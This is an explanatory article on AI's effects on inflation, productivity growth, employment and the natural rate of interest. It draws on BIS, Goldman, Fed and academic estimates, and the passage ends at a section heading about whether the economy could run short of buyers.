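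The official index also makes no explicit adjustment for quality. If a spreadsheet program costs 30% more but now includes an AI assistant that some customers would have paid for, its quality-adjusted price has risen by less than 30%. Barbarino and colleagues tried to estimate the improvement from the scores of successive AI models on standard tests. In one of their scenarios, adjusting for quality and removing the flash drives together offset well over half of the rise. That scenario probably overstates the correction for most people, because a model that is better at mathematics and law is little help to somebody who uses a spreadsheet to plan a holiday.

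The BEA planned to change how it measures prices for software, legal services and portfolio management in revisions due on 30 September. Analysts expected the changes together to lower core PCE inflation by about 0.2 percentage points, according to Axios' *Measurement tweaks will make inflation data look better* (2026). Part of AI's apparent effect on inflation could therefore disappear even if no prices fall.

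### Construction labour and materials

The BIS lists construction as a bottleneck that could add to inflation, but there is much less evidence for this than for chips or electricity. The BIS gives no figures for construction wages or building materials, and the US shortage of construction workers that Baker mentioned is partly due to deportations.

The best evidence on materials is the value of US imports of refined copper, which Horwich reports rose by 150% after 2023. But that figure combines price and quantity, and copper is also used in houses and cars. Rising power engineering prices are slightly stronger evidence, because data centres and the new power stations that supply them both need that work.

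Higher building costs also take a long time to reach consumers. The CPI and PCE indices exclude the purchase price of new homes and measure housing costs mainly through rents, which respond only after developers have built fewer flats than they otherwise would have. A data centre that hires away electricians in 2026 could plausibly raise local rents in 2029. Higher repair costs reach consumers faster, because a household that needs new wiring has to outbid the data centre for an electrician. So far, though, US rents have been cooling, which suggests that any effect from AI is small.

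### Export prices of AI goods

Aldasoro and colleagues charted US export prices for goods with high AI content and for other goods, setting both to 100 in February 2023. The AI goods became markedly more expensive over the past two years, while other prices fell or stayed roughly flat. The researchers do not give exact figures.

The BIS cites Waugh (2026), *Trade in AI-Related Products*, as a source for the comparison. Waugh, an adviser at the Minneapolis Fed, used a language model to sort more than 18,000 product codes by their relevance to AI infrastructure. The model put 645 of them in the top group, including cooling equipment and copper as well as chips. Different instructions and a simpler method without a language model gave similar results.

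Waugh's main findings are about the value of trade, not prices. US imports of AI-related products grew by 73% between 2023 and 2025, while other imports grew by 3%. Larger quantities alone could explain that growth, so the export price comparison in the July paper is better evidence that AI goods have become scarce.

The comparison also suggests that shortages mattered more than a general excess of spending, at least for goods. If the whole US economy had been overheating, the prices of other exports should have risen too. The comparison provides little evidence about services such as restaurant meals and haircuts, which make up most of what consumers buy and which the United States mostly does not export.

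Abroad, the same price rises can add to inflation through higher demand or higher costs. Korea, Taiwan, Malaysia and Singapore earn more for the chips and other AI goods they sell, so their terms of trade (the price of a country's exports relative to the price of its imports) have improved. Their national income has grown much more than the quantity they produce, and if households and firms spend the extra income, domestic demand rises. In Korea, much of the gain may never reach ordinary households, because five companies accounted for 43% of export earnings in the first quarter of 2026. Countries that import the equipment face higher costs.

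### AI's total effect on inflation

Aldasoro and colleagues called AI's effect on inflation modest so far, citing a note by Abecasis, *AI and (measured) inflation*. According to Lichtenberg, Abecasis estimated in May that AI had added about 0.3 percentage points to core PCE inflation and 0.1 points to core CPI over the previous year, and would add as much again over the next 12 months. Part of the effect comes from the way the statistics treat software.

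| Estimate | Measure | Effect of AI, percentage points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abecasis, year to May 2026 | US core PCE | 0.3 | Lichtenberg |
| Abecasis, year to May 2026 | US core CPI | 0.1 | Lichtenberg |
| Goldman, electricity only, next couple of years | US headline PCE | 0.1–0.2 | Lichtenberg |
| Peters, July 2026 | US core PCE | 0.2, rising to 0.5 by the end of 2026 | Star-Telegram |
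| Peters, July 2026 | Average of other rich economies | 0.1 | Star-Telegram |
| "Many economists", July 2026 | US core consumer prices | About 0.5 by the end of 2026 | Rugaber |

Megan Peters, who also works at Goldman, called AI-driven inflation mostly "a U.S. story". This is partly because software and accessories have a weight of about 1% in the PCE index but less than 0.5% in the indexes of other developed economies, so the same price rise adds at least twice as much to measured inflation in the United States.

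Every row except the last comes from Goldman, so the rough agreement between them is less reassuring than it looks. The Goldman estimates add up the effects of hardware, software and electricity, so they would miss much of the effect of extra spending on other prices, such as a restaurant charging more because its customers' shares have gone up. They also count improvements in software as price rises. These errors work in opposite directions, and no one has measured either well enough to say which is larger.

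Even half a percentage point is smaller than the effect of the energy shock. In March 2026, US energy prices rose by 10.9% in one month and consumer prices by 0.9%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2026). Petrol alone accounted for nearly three quarters of the rise in consumer prices. Energy accounted for over 40% of a 0.6% increase in April and over 60% of a 0.5% increase in May, according to the bureau's next two releases. These contributions add up to about 1.2 percentage points in three months. Abecasis's estimate for AI was 0.3 points over a whole year, on an index that gives AI-related goods much more weight.

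AI looks more important when energy is excluded. Core PCE inflation was 3.4% in May, 1.4 points above the Federal Reserve's target. An AI effect of 0.2 to 0.3 points would explain between a seventh and a fifth of that gap, and 0.5 points would explain about a third. AI was also adding to inflation while energy was adding less. CPI inflation fell from 4.2% in May to 3.7% in September, according to EconoTimes' *US consumer prices rise 0.4% in October from prior month* (2026), even as computers became more expensive.

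### Will supply catch up?

Memory makers have repeatedly built factories when prices were high, and prices have collapsed when the factories opened at about the same time. AI's contribution to inflation would fall to zero once chip prices levelled off, and it would turn negative if they fell. Peters expected the pressure from memory to peak before the end of 2026. On this view, a central bank that raised its policy rate because of expensive laptops would be slowing the economy just as the problem went away.

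The October figures do not show a peak yet. Aldasoro and colleagues also give a reason to expect a longer shortage. AI companies have increased their investment far more than semiconductor producers have. If the hyperscalers spend another record amount in 2027, new chip factories may only keep up with the new orders. The factories also need builders, electricians and power, so expanding supply adds to demand in the meantime.

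Electricity supply will take longer to expand, because a utility has to get permission for a power station or transmission line and order the equipment before building it. Power stations and liquefied natural gas (LNG) plants both use gas turbines. The BIS reports that makers of turbines for LNG plants already had order backlogs of three to five years before the Iran war, and that repairs to damaged energy facilities in the Gulf could add to the wait. Goldman expects data centres' share of US electricity demand to rise from about 6% to 11% by the end of the decade, and the experts Rugaber consulted thought AI would keep pushing up utility costs into 2028 or beyond.

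However, the items that could stay expensive for longest have added less to core inflation than others have. If electricity prices rise by 6% a year instead of 2%, the faster rise directly adds about 0.1 percentage points to inflation each year, and Goldman expects most of that effect to be gone by 2028. AI would keep adding several tenths of a point only if chips and software kept getting more expensive every year or the price rises spread to wages.

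## Whether AI productivity will bring inflation down

Those who hope AI will lower inflation argue that if it lets people produce more in an hour, each unit costs less to make, firms charge less for it, and prices rise more slowly. Kevin Warsh, who chairs the Federal Reserve, has used a version of this argument to support interest rate cuts.

Suppose an accountant earns $40 an hour and takes ten hours to prepare a company's tax return. Labour costs $400 and overheads add $200, so the return costs the accounting firm $600. With AI the accountant needs eight hours, so labour costs $320. The AI software adds $20 and overheads stay at $200, so the return now costs $540, which is 10% less.

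This saving might not lower inflation. If the accountant's pay rises by 25%, to $50 an hour, to match the 25% more work done per hour, labour costs $400 again and the saving is gone. A firm with few competitors may keep the $60 as profit. If the firm does charge less, its customers will spend the money on something else, whose price may then go up. For AI to lower inflation across the economy, output per hour has to rise faster than pay, firms have to pass on the saving, and total spending has to grow more slowly than the economy's capacity to produce.

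The improvements also have to continue, because a one-time improvement, like a one-time jump in the oil price, affects annual inflation for only twelve months.

### From single tasks to the whole economy

The BIS cites experiments in which AI often cut the time a task took by 20 to 50%. In one of them, *Experimental evidence on the productivity effects of generative artificial intelligence*, Noy and Zhang (2023) paid 453 college-educated professionals to do writing tasks typical of their jobs, such as press releases and short reports, and gave a randomly chosen half access to ChatGPT. Those with access took 40% less time on average, and graders gave their work higher marks. Because the choice was random, the difference is very likely due to ChatGPT and not to better writers having picked it.

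In most of these experiments, less experienced workers gained more than senior ones. Gambacorta, a BIS economist who ran a coding experiment, found that senior programmers asked the AI for help less often than juniors but accepted about the same share of its suggestions. That suggests the seniors gained less partly because they used it less.

Noy and Zhang tested the ChatGPT of early 2023, and most of the other experiments the BIS cites also used models that are now old. Current models can do much longer and harder tasks, so the experiments probably understate how much time AI can save on a single task today.

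Time savings on individual tasks are a poor guide to savings across the whole economy. Suppose AI cuts the time for writing reports by 40%. An office worker who spends a fifth of the week on reports would save 8% of the week. If a quarter of all workers have jobs like this and the rest save nothing, the economy saves 2% of its working hours.

Survey results are close to this. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025) found that people who used generative AI reported saving 5.4% of their working hours, or about 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week. Across all workers, including those who did not use AI, the saving was 1.4%. If people spent all of that time on other work, output per hour would rise by about 1.4%, or a little under half a percentage point a year over the three years after ChatGPT came out. But workers estimated the savings themselves, and some presumably didn't spend all of the saved time working.

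Studies of whole companies also find smaller gains than the experiments do. State Street cites a 2026 estimate by the BIS economist Iñaki Aldasoro and coauthors that AI raised firms' productivity by about 4%.

Economists usually state their forecasts as changes in total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. TFP is a better guide to costs than output per hour, because a firm has to pay for its servers as well as its staff. According to the BIS, most estimates of AI's long-run effect are below 1% a year. Aldasoro and colleagues give a median of around 0.5 percentage points a year in their July paper.

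The effect will vary a lot between industries. Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024), in *Miracle or Myth?*, estimated that AI could add up to 3 percentage points to growth in knowledge-intensive services such as finance, but much less in farming, fishing and mining. They also warned of a Baumol effect, in which the industries that improve least come to make up a larger share of the economy. If AI makes legal advice cheap, people will spend more of their income on haircuts and nursing care, where productivity grows slowly. Slow tasks can also limit the gains from speeding up others. Designing a house in a day instead of a month does little to increase the supply of houses if bricklaying takes as long as before.

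The aggregate studies in the BIS chapter date from 2024 and 2025, and their estimates depend on assumptions about which tasks AI can do and how many firms will use it. Those estimates could be much too low. The BIS thinks productivity gains could be larger if AI learns to automate the creation of knowledge.

Even the median, an extra 0.5 points of TFP growth, would matter for inflation. If pay and other input prices grow as before, it reduces the growth of unit costs by 0.5 points. Inflation would then be 0.5 points lower for as long as the faster growth lasts if firms pass on the whole saving, or 0.25 points lower if they pass on half. The smaller reduction is slightly less than the 0.3 points that Goldman's Abecasis thought AI had added to core PCE inflation over the year to May.

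### Why the gains may come late

Suppose ten lawyers draft 100 contracts a month. Their firm buys an AI system, and for a year they spend a tenth of their time writing templates, learning to check the AI's drafts and deciding who should do what. They draft 90 contracts a month in the same hours, so measured productivity falls by 10%. The year after, they draft 120 a month.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) called this pattern the productivity J-curve, because measured productivity dips before it climbs. During the dip, the lawyers did useful work reorganising the firm, but statisticians mostly do not count that work as output, so they overstate the decline. Later they also overstate the recovery, recording a rise of a third, from 90 to 120, although the firm is only 20% more productive than it was before it bought the system.

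Something similar happened with electricity. Many factories gained little when they first replaced a steam engine with an electric motor. The larger gains came after they had rearranged their machines to suit electric power, which took decades.

During the dip, the J-curve would tend to raise inflation, since the law firm is paying ten lawyers for nine lawyers' worth of contracts. Most companies may take some time to get through it, because many have barely begun to reorganise. Aldasoro and colleagues describe these firms as still waiting and experimenting, held back by uncertainty about costs, regulation and the reliability of AI.

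However, AI could spread faster than electricity did. In a July 2024 policy brief, Aldasoro, Doerr and colleagues pointed out that AI costs users very little and needs only an internet connection. A factory owner in 1900 had to buy motors and sometimes construct a new building.

The problem with the J-curve is that it can explain almost any disappointing figure. Productivity growth would be weak if firms were busy reorganising, but also if AI were not much use to them. Better evidence would be that the heaviest users of AI were already raising their productivity faster than other firms.

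There is a little evidence that AI is raising productivity. The BIS found larger productivity gains since the third quarter of 2024 in US sectors more exposed to AI. Aldasoro and colleagues found that countries better prepared for AI in 2023 tended to have faster growth in labour productivity over the next two years. But the BIS measured a sector's exposure by the share of data scientists among its workers, and industries that employ many data scientists, such as technology and finance, might have improved faster than others even without generative AI.

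### US productivity in 2025 and 2026

US output per hour outside farming grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Reuters' *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics published the figure on 8 December, up from its first estimate of 3.6%.

A single quarter's growth is weak evidence of a long-run trend. Productivity grew at a rate of only 0.3% in the first quarter, as Quartz (2026) reported in June, and 2.1% in the second. It rose 2.4% over the year to the third quarter.

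The upward revision followed from the one to GDP, so part of it also reflects lower estimates of software prices.

Still, 2.4% is a good rate by recent standards. In BLS's *Productivity, output, and inputs*, a closely related measure grew by an average of 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019 and 2.1% from 2019 to 2024. The 2.4% rate is almost a percentage point above the 2007–19 average, but only about 0.3 points above the 2019–24 average. Most of the improvement was therefore already present in 2019–24, and generative AI was not in wide use for much of that period.

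TFP has been less encouraging. The annual figures below come from FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* series on TFP and labour productivity.

| Year | Growth in output per hour, % | Growth in TFP, % |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| 2022 | −1.6 | −1.1 |
| 2023 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| 2024 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 2025 | 2.2 | 0.8 |

Total factor productivity (TFP) growth slowed in 2024 and again in 2025, while AI investment soared. In 2025, output rose by 2.6% and the combined input of labour and capital by 1.7%, according to BLS's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026). Well over half the growth in output per hour came from more equipment per hour worked and changes in workforce skills. AI servers are part of that equipment and may well help people produce more, but firms have to pay for them, so unit costs fall by less than the growth in output per hour suggests.

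Productivity growth is weaker still when measured by total factor productivity, adjusted for how intensively firms use their workers and machines. The St. Louis Fed's *Can AI Optimism Raise Inflation?* (2026), by Miguel Faria-e-Castro and Serdar Ozkan, cites estimates that this measure had grown by 1.11% a year since the release of ChatGPT, slightly less than its historical average of 1.23%. Over the four quarters of 2025, it grew by 0.32%.

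Any effect of AI is also small compared with routine data revisions. Early in 2026, BLS lowered its estimates of hours worked in 2024 and 2025. Largely as a result, its estimate of average productivity growth in the current business cycle rose from 2.0% to 2.2%.

US employers added 63,000 jobs a month in the third quarter, which is few for an economy growing at 4.3%. Reuters suggests that higher productivity could explain this. But firms worried about the economy may also put off hiring and ask existing staff to do more, which raises output per hour for a time without any new technology.

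The official figures are consistent with AI adding a few tenths of a percentage point to annual productivity growth, or adding nothing so far. They do not yet show a gain big enough to bring inflation down by itself.

### Will firms cut their prices?

Firms' unit labour costs (the labour cost of producing one unit of output) fell at an annual rate of 2.0% in the third quarter, because output per hour grew at a rate of 4.9% and pay per hour at about 3%. If productivity had grown at the second quarter's rate, the same pay rises would have increased unit labour costs by almost 1%.

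Unit labour costs rose by 1.8% over the year, while consumer prices rose by 3.7% in the year to September. Expensive energy explains part of the difference, and tariffs and wider profit margins may explain some of the rest. Modest growth in labour costs had not been enough to bring inflation back to target.

Firms will probably pass on savings eventually. Chad Syverson, one of the economists who proposed the J-curve, describes a business's productivity as one of the best predictors of the prices its customers pay. If one accounting firm can use AI to prepare a tax return for $540, it can take customers from rivals that charge $600. Those rivals will then have to adopt AI or accept lower profits.

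This depends on competition, both among accountants and among the companies that sell them AI. If only one company sold a good accounting model, it could raise its fee from $20 to almost $80 per return and keep nearly all of the $60 difference. So far, some large software companies have charged more for products with AI features.

Much of the saving will also reach consumers indirectly. In his September speech, Hernández de Cos said that generative AI had delivered its strongest gains in finance, professional services and information services. Households buy some of these services, but other businesses buy a lot of them. Suppose accounting, legal advice and software make up 5% of a restaurant's costs and become 10% cheaper. The restaurant saves 0.5%, or 10 cents on a $20 meal, and may not pass that on until it next reprints the menu.

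### Spending before the gains arrive

Even if AI raises productivity and firms pass on the savings, inflation may rise first, because people can spend money before they earn it.

Imagine a town of 100 households that each earn $60,000 a year and spend all of it in the town. Total spending is $6 million, which is exactly what the town can supply at current prices. The households then learn that AI will raise their incomes by 5%, or $3,000, next year. Each takes $1,000 out of savings to spend a third of that increase now. They try to spend $6.1 million, but the town can still produce only $6 million worth of goods at the old prices. If nobody can work longer hours or bring in goods from elsewhere, prices rise by about 1.7%.

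Next year the town can produce 5% more, or $6.3 million worth at the original prices. The households put the $1,000 back into savings and spend $62,000 each, which comes to $6.2 million. Supply now exceeds spending, so prices come under pressure to fall.

More realistic models have the same mechanism, although a real economy has more slack than this example and a central bank that can raise its policy rate to persuade people to postpone spending. Aldasoro, Doerr and colleagues (2024) used a model of the US economy with many industries in *The impact of artificial intelligence on output and inflation*. They assumed that AI speeds up TFP growth for ten years, with larger gains in industries whose workers rely on abilities that AI can assist. Finance and insurance ranked near the top of their scale and farming near the bottom. They ran the model twice, once assuming that households and firms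 anticipate the gains and once assuming that they do not.

When AI's productivity gains come as a surprise, supply grows before spending does, so inflation falls at first and the central bank lowers its policy rate. Higher incomes and new investment then raise demand, inflation rises moderately, and the policy rate ends up higher than it started. When people expect the gains, inflation rises at once because households consume more straight away, while investment takes longer to pick up.

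In Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan's model, households and firms come to expect much higher productivity in a year. They spend more immediately, and inflation and the policy rate both rise. If the gains arrive on schedule, inflation falls back towards 2% and the central bank can cut its rate. If the gains never arrive, output growth drops sharply while inflation stays high, because the economy's capacity hasn't grown to match the earlier spending.

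| Model | What people expect | Inflation at first | Inflation later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aldasoro, Doerr and colleagues | Nothing, and the gains arrive | Falls | Rises moderately |
| Aldasoro, Doerr and colleagues | Gains, which arrive | Rises | Ends up in the same place as in the surprise case |
| St. Louis Fed | Gains, which arrive after a year | Rises | Falls back towards 2% |
| St. Louis Fed | Gains, which never arrive | Rises | Stays high |

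Inflation depends heavily on how the central bank responds. Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan also ran a version in which the Federal Reserve held its rate constant. Inflation rose much more at first and stayed above target even after the productivity gains had arrived, partly because higher productivity raised the neutral interest rate, so the unchanged policy rate stimulated the economy more and more. Cutting rates in anticipation of AI productivity gains would carry the same danger.

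Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan's timetable may be too short, though, because a firm that has to reorganise could need much longer than a year. That would leave more time for spending to run ahead of supply. Their model also treats productivity growth as independent of interest rates. They acknowledge that higher rates might slow AI adoption by discouraging investment, so raising them to fight inflation now could delay the productivity growth that would lower it later.

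BIS economists have changed their emphasis on which case is more likely. In their July 2024 brief, Aldasoro, Doerr and colleagues thought, based on earlier technologies, that the productivity gains were more likely to come as a surprise and inflation to fall. Two of them, Aldasoro and Gambacorta, also worked on the July 2026 paper, which says the standard models tend to predict higher inflation.

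The newer view fits events better. Companies would not be spending a trillion dollars on AI over two years if they expected nothing from it, and share prices have risen on the same hopes. It is less clear that ordinary households expect to be richer. They may spend more anyway because rising share prices have increased their wealth, but that mostly applies to households that own a lot of shares. Others may worry that AI will threaten their jobs.

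### Job losses and the fear of them

AI could lower inflation through job losses even if it made nothing cheaper to produce. Suppose an insurer replaces ten claims handlers, who each earn $50,000, with an AI system that costs $500,000 a year. The insurer's costs stay the same, so it has no reason to change its premiums. But the ten handlers lose their pay and cut back on meals out and holidays. The $500,000 goes to an AI company, whose owners are likely to save more of it than the handlers did. Total spending falls, and restaurants find it harder to raise their prices.

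Even if nobody loses their job, the fear of being replaced by AI can have a similar effect, because it may lead people to save more and settle for smaller pay rises.

If inflation falls because AI has reduced costs, people can keep their jobs and buy more with their pay. If it falls because workers such as claims handlers have lost their jobs, the economy is producing less than it could, and the central bank has a stronger case for cutting its policy rate. *Monetary Policy in an AI-Driven Two-Speed Economy* (Brault, Haghighi and Yang, 2026), a Bank of Canada staff paper, builds this distinction into a model by separating augmentation, in which AI makes workers more productive at their existing tasks, from automation, in which it takes tasks away from them. The model also assumes that employers are reluctant to cut wages in cash terms, so when demand for a group of workers falls, more of them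 tend to become unemployed.

How long displaced workers stay unemployed depends partly on their skills. A claims handler cannot start work as an electrician right away. Aldasoro, Doerr and colleagues argued in their 2024 brief that a bad match between old skills and new jobs would reduce consumption and make AI more disinflationary. The mismatch could also add to inflation in some trades, because employers who cannot fill vacancies have to offer higher pay. The July 2026 paper found some sign of worse matching between vacancies and the unemployed in countries further ahead with AI.

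There is little evidence that AI has caused job losses. Hernández de Cos said in September that displacement had been limited so far, with early signs in customer support, programming and administrative work. Aldasoro and colleagues found that US employment grew about 0.8 percentage points less in sectors highly exposed to AI than in less exposed ones. They write that this gap opened between the third quarters of 2023 and 2025, but their chart and the data behind it begin in the third quarter of 2024. If the later date is right, the gap opened over one year instead of two.

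A gap of 0.8 points means eight fewer jobs in a sector with 1,000 workers. The total job loss could be smaller than the gap suggests, because a programmer who leaves a software company for a hospital lowers employment in one group and raises it in the other. The measure of exposure is again the share of data scientists, so the result may partly reflect the technology industry's cutbacks after heavy hiring during the pandemic.

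Aldasoro and colleagues also report that unemployment rose by 0.75 percentage points between 2023 and 2025 in countries that were better prepared for AI, and stayed flat in the others. This is weaker evidence, because the better-prepared countries are mostly rich, and central banks in many of them had just raised interest rates steeply to cool the labour market.

The paper reports that nearly 80% of firms indicated in recent earnings calls that they planned to automate more production and replace more labour. Hernández de Cos repeated the figure in a September speech. The accompanying chart does not appear to support it, because the labels on its scale stop at 60%. The BIS's June chapter has a similar chart with the same scale. The 80% may refer to a narrower group, such as firms that discussed AI at all, but neither the paper nor the speech explains this.

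The chart also uses a broad definition, counting any "actual or potential reduction in labour input due to AI or automation", and a language model classified the calls. A call could qualify if an executive said that AI might one day allow slower hiring. Executives also know that investors like to hear about AI. The upward trend in such remarks is probably real, but 80% is not a reliable estimate of the share of firms about to replace workers.

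Workers' fear may show up in pay sooner than in employment, because workers can lose bargaining power while they still have their jobs. US hourly pay grew at an annual rate of about 3% in both the second and third quarters of 2026, less than consumer price inflation. Pay falling behind prices is consistent with workers being afraid to ask for more, but it is also what usually happens after a jump in energy prices, when few employers raise pay at once to cover their staff's fuel bills.

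## AI and the natural rate of interest

The natural rate of interest, or r-star, is the inflation-adjusted rate that keeps output at potential and inflation stable. It rises when people spend AI's gains before they arrive and falls when they save because they fear for their jobs, and the central bank has to move its interest rate in the same direction to keep inflation stable.

A central bank sets its policy rate, but the natural rate of interest, or r-star, depends on how much everyone else wants to save and invest. The policy rate includes compensation for inflation, while r-star does not. If r-star is 1% and people expect 2% inflation, a policy rate of 3% neither stimulates the economy nor holds it back. A higher policy rate would hold the economy back, and a lower one would stimulate it.

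Bond yields also differ from r-star. The yield on a ten-year government bond depends on the policy rates investors expect over the next ten years and the extra return they want for the risk of being wrong. The BIS attributes part of the rise in long-term yields in 2026 to worries about public finances. Some of that rise may be compensation for risk, which would not mean the economy could withstand a higher policy rate.

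A rush to build data centres can raise r-star for a few years, because many firms want to borrow at once. Its longer-run level depends on slower changes in growth, saving and debt.

### Growth and risk

The standard formula for r-star in the long run is:

r-star = impatience + (aversion to uneven consumption × expected growth)

Impatience is the return people would want for waiting even if they expected their income to stay the same. Growth here means growth in consumption per person. Aversion to uneven consumption measures how much people dislike having little now and plenty later. Somebody who earns $50,000 and expects to earn $100,000 in ten years would like to borrow and spend some of that money now. If everybody wants to do this, there are too few lenders, and the interest rate rises until enough people are willing to wait.

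Suppose impatience is 0.5% and expected growth is 1.5% a year. If the aversion coefficient is 1, r-star is 2%, and it rises to 2.5% if AI adds half a percentage point to growth. If the coefficient is 2, the same increase in growth raises r-star from 3.5% to 4.5%. Half a point is roughly the median estimate of what AI will add to annual productivity growth, so even a fairly ordinary AI boom could matter for interest rates.

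The formula leaves out risk. People who are unsure about their future income save more as a precaution, which lowers r-star. A common extension subtracts half the squared coefficient times the variance of growth. If the coefficient is 2 and growth has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, this lowers r-star by only ½ × 4 × 0.0004, or 0.08 percentage points. If AI made the future so unpredictable that the standard deviation rose to 10 points, the reduction would grow to 2 points, and the increase would cancel nearly all the effect of an extra percentage point of growth.

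Wachter and Wachter found a large effect of this kind. They estimated that AI companies' investment plans and share prices imply average long-run growth of about 7% a year. Their model uses a coefficient of 1, so an increase in growth from 2% to 7% should raise r-star by five percentage points. But the risk-free interest rate in the model rises by only about half a point, because 7% is an average over very different futures and people save in case they get a bad one. The extra return investors want for holding shares rises by about three points. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* contrasts this result with that of Chow and colleagues (2026), who found that AI has a large effect on interest rates.

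Many economists still expect AI to raise r-star. A Reuters columnist described a growing consensus in 2026 that it would do so by speeding up growth and turning savings into investment. The column cited a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend $7.6 trillion on AI over five years.

*Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?*, by the asset manager PIMCO, argues that the evidence gives little support to the view that AI will raise r-star, and that precautionary saving could lower it instead. It cites *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), in which Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term US bond yields tended to fall after the release of major AI models, the opposite of what the simple formula predicts. But there have been few such releases, and yields also move for other reasons. PIMCO also manages many bonds, which gain value when interest rates fall.

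### The BIS's four scenarios

The formula treats the economy as a single household, so it cannot show what happens if AI moves income from workers to the owners of capital. To study that, the BIS used a model with both kinds of household, described in Box C of the June chapter. In the model, workers spend a larger share of any extra income than capital owners do. Production consists of many tasks, and AI can take over a growing share of them. Firms pay for further invention and automation only if they expect sales profitable enough to cover the cost.

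Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul, the BIS economist who also wrote *The AI investment race*, built the model. The research index IDEAS lists the published version as BIS Working Paper 1381, *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*. Rungcharoenkitkul matched the model's starting point to data on the labour share (workers' share of national income) and to existing estimates of r-star, then produced four scenarios by varying how much work AI can automate and how far innovation depends on consumer demand.

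| Scenario | Output growth | Labour share | r-star |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Stays at 2% a year | Higher than in the demand bottleneck | Stays at its pre-AI level |
| Bounded productivity boost | Rises by a constant margin | Higher than in the demand bottleneck | Rises |
| Transformative AI | Keeps accelerating | Falls towards zero | Rises |
| Demand bottleneck | Rises, then falls below 2% | Falls, but less than with transformative AI | Rises, then falls below its pre-AI level |

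In the bounded boost scenario, AI makes an extra server or factory more profitable, so firms want to borrow more and the natural rate of interest (r-star) rises. The scenario involves a kind of permanent shift in trend growth that the BIS notes has not occurred since the Industrial Revolution.

In the transformative AI scenario, the technology improves itself and growth has no fixed limit. An economy that grows by 2% a year doubles in size in 35 years, and one that grows by 4% doubles in 18. With transformative AI, the doubling time keeps getting shorter.

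The demand bottleneck begins the same way, with faster growth and a higher r-star. But automation moves income away from workers, who would have spent most of it on goods and services, and into more AI investment. Firms eventually realise the market for what AI produces will shrink, and they stop paying for innovation. Growth slows, fewer projects are worth borrowing for, and r-star falls.

The BIS also estimated r-star in 2040 under each scenario and plotted the results on a scale from 0 to 2%. That range is narrow given how different the scenarios are, but wide for a central bank, because with inflation at 2% the neutral policy rate could be anywhere from 2% to 4%.

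The BIS does not say how likely each scenario is. The model cannot show whether a demand bottleneck will happen, because the strength of the link between consumers and innovation is an assumption. In the transformative AI scenario, the labour share falls even further but growth accelerates, presumably because innovation there depends less on what workers can buy.

According to the BIS, r-star also depends on how quickly competition reduces AI companies' profits and how fast their equipment becomes obsolete. Faster obsolescence could push r-star either way. If chips last three years instead of six, a company has to buy twice as many each year to keep the same capacity, which adds to borrowing. But each chip also has less time to earn back its price, so the company may own fewer.

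### Why inflation follows r-star

Suppose r-star is 1% and inflation is 2%, so a policy rate of 3% is neutral. AI then raises r-star to 2%, but the central bank leaves its rate at 3%. Borrowing still costs 1% after inflation, which is now one percentage point below r-star. As a result, total spending exceeds what the economy can sustainably produce, and prices rise faster.

The problem then reinforces itself. Once people expect inflation of 3%, a policy rate of 3% means that borrowing costs nothing after inflation. The policy rate was one percentage point too low before, and now it is two points too low.

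If r-star falls to 0% instead, the same policy rate of 3% is one percentage point too high. People spend too little and inflation slows. When expected inflation reaches 1%, the real interest rate has risen to 2%, and the economy weakens further.

This is why the BIS expects inflation pressure to move in the same direction as r-star. The pressure is upward if expected productivity gains increase demand on balance, and downward if the demand bottleneck dominates. A central bank could prevent either by moving its policy rate in step with r-star. But a large fall in r-star would be harder to deal with than a rise, because the bank can raise its rate as far as necessary but cannot cut it far below zero, where people would rather hold cash than pay a bank to keep their money.

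### Could growth keep accelerating?

The case for the transformative scenario comes largely from *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review since revised. Today, a company that buys twice as many computers also needs more people to use them, and the supply of people grows slowly. If machines could do all the work, including building more machines, the economy could expand its workforce as fast as it could build factories. Growth would rise dramatically and the labour share would fall.

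The BIS puts more emphasis on AI that can improve itself by automating research. Trammell and Korinek think this would speed up the transformation but might not be enough on its own.

The BIS cites *Past automation and future AI* (2026), by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, for the main reason to expect slower progress. When tasks depend strongly on one another, the slowest one limits the speed of the whole job. If AI speeds up only the design of a house, for example, bricklaying still limits how fast the house can be finished. If a product takes ten hours to make and AI cuts nine of them to almost nothing, output per hour rises nearly tenfold, but it can't rise much further unless the tenth hour is shortened too. In general, if AI makes a fraction *s* of the work instantaneous, output per hour can rise by a factor of at most 1/(1 − *s*), which is 2 if AI does half the work and 100 if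 it does 99%.

Growth could still be very fast despite weak links of this kind. If AI halved the remaining human work every ten years, output per hour would double over the same period, growing about 7% a year. But growth would accelerate without limit only if AI took over the last tasks too, or the remaining ones at an ever faster pace. Research also has weak links. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* cites work by Aghion, Jones and Jones on how bottlenecks can slow the production of ideas. BIS economists report that Trammell and Korinek themselves think today's economies still depend on human work in this way.

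AI's recent research results have made the transformative scenario more plausible. In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of how quickly the work of multiplying two large matrices grows with their size, a problem people had worked on for decades (Andreas Maier, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, 2026). The same month, all the forecasters in the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. But some advances, unlike a proof, need clinical trials or new power stations. Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) shows that AI's effect on a field depends on how many of its research tasks AI performs, how good it is at them and how severe the remaining bottlenecks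 are. Ege Erdil and Besiroglu's *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) took seriously the idea that AI could make growth about ten times faster, but Erdil expects a longer wait than the forecasters do. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published in November, Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. R-star could still rise long before then if people came to expect full automation and began spending more.

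### Could the economy run short of buyers?

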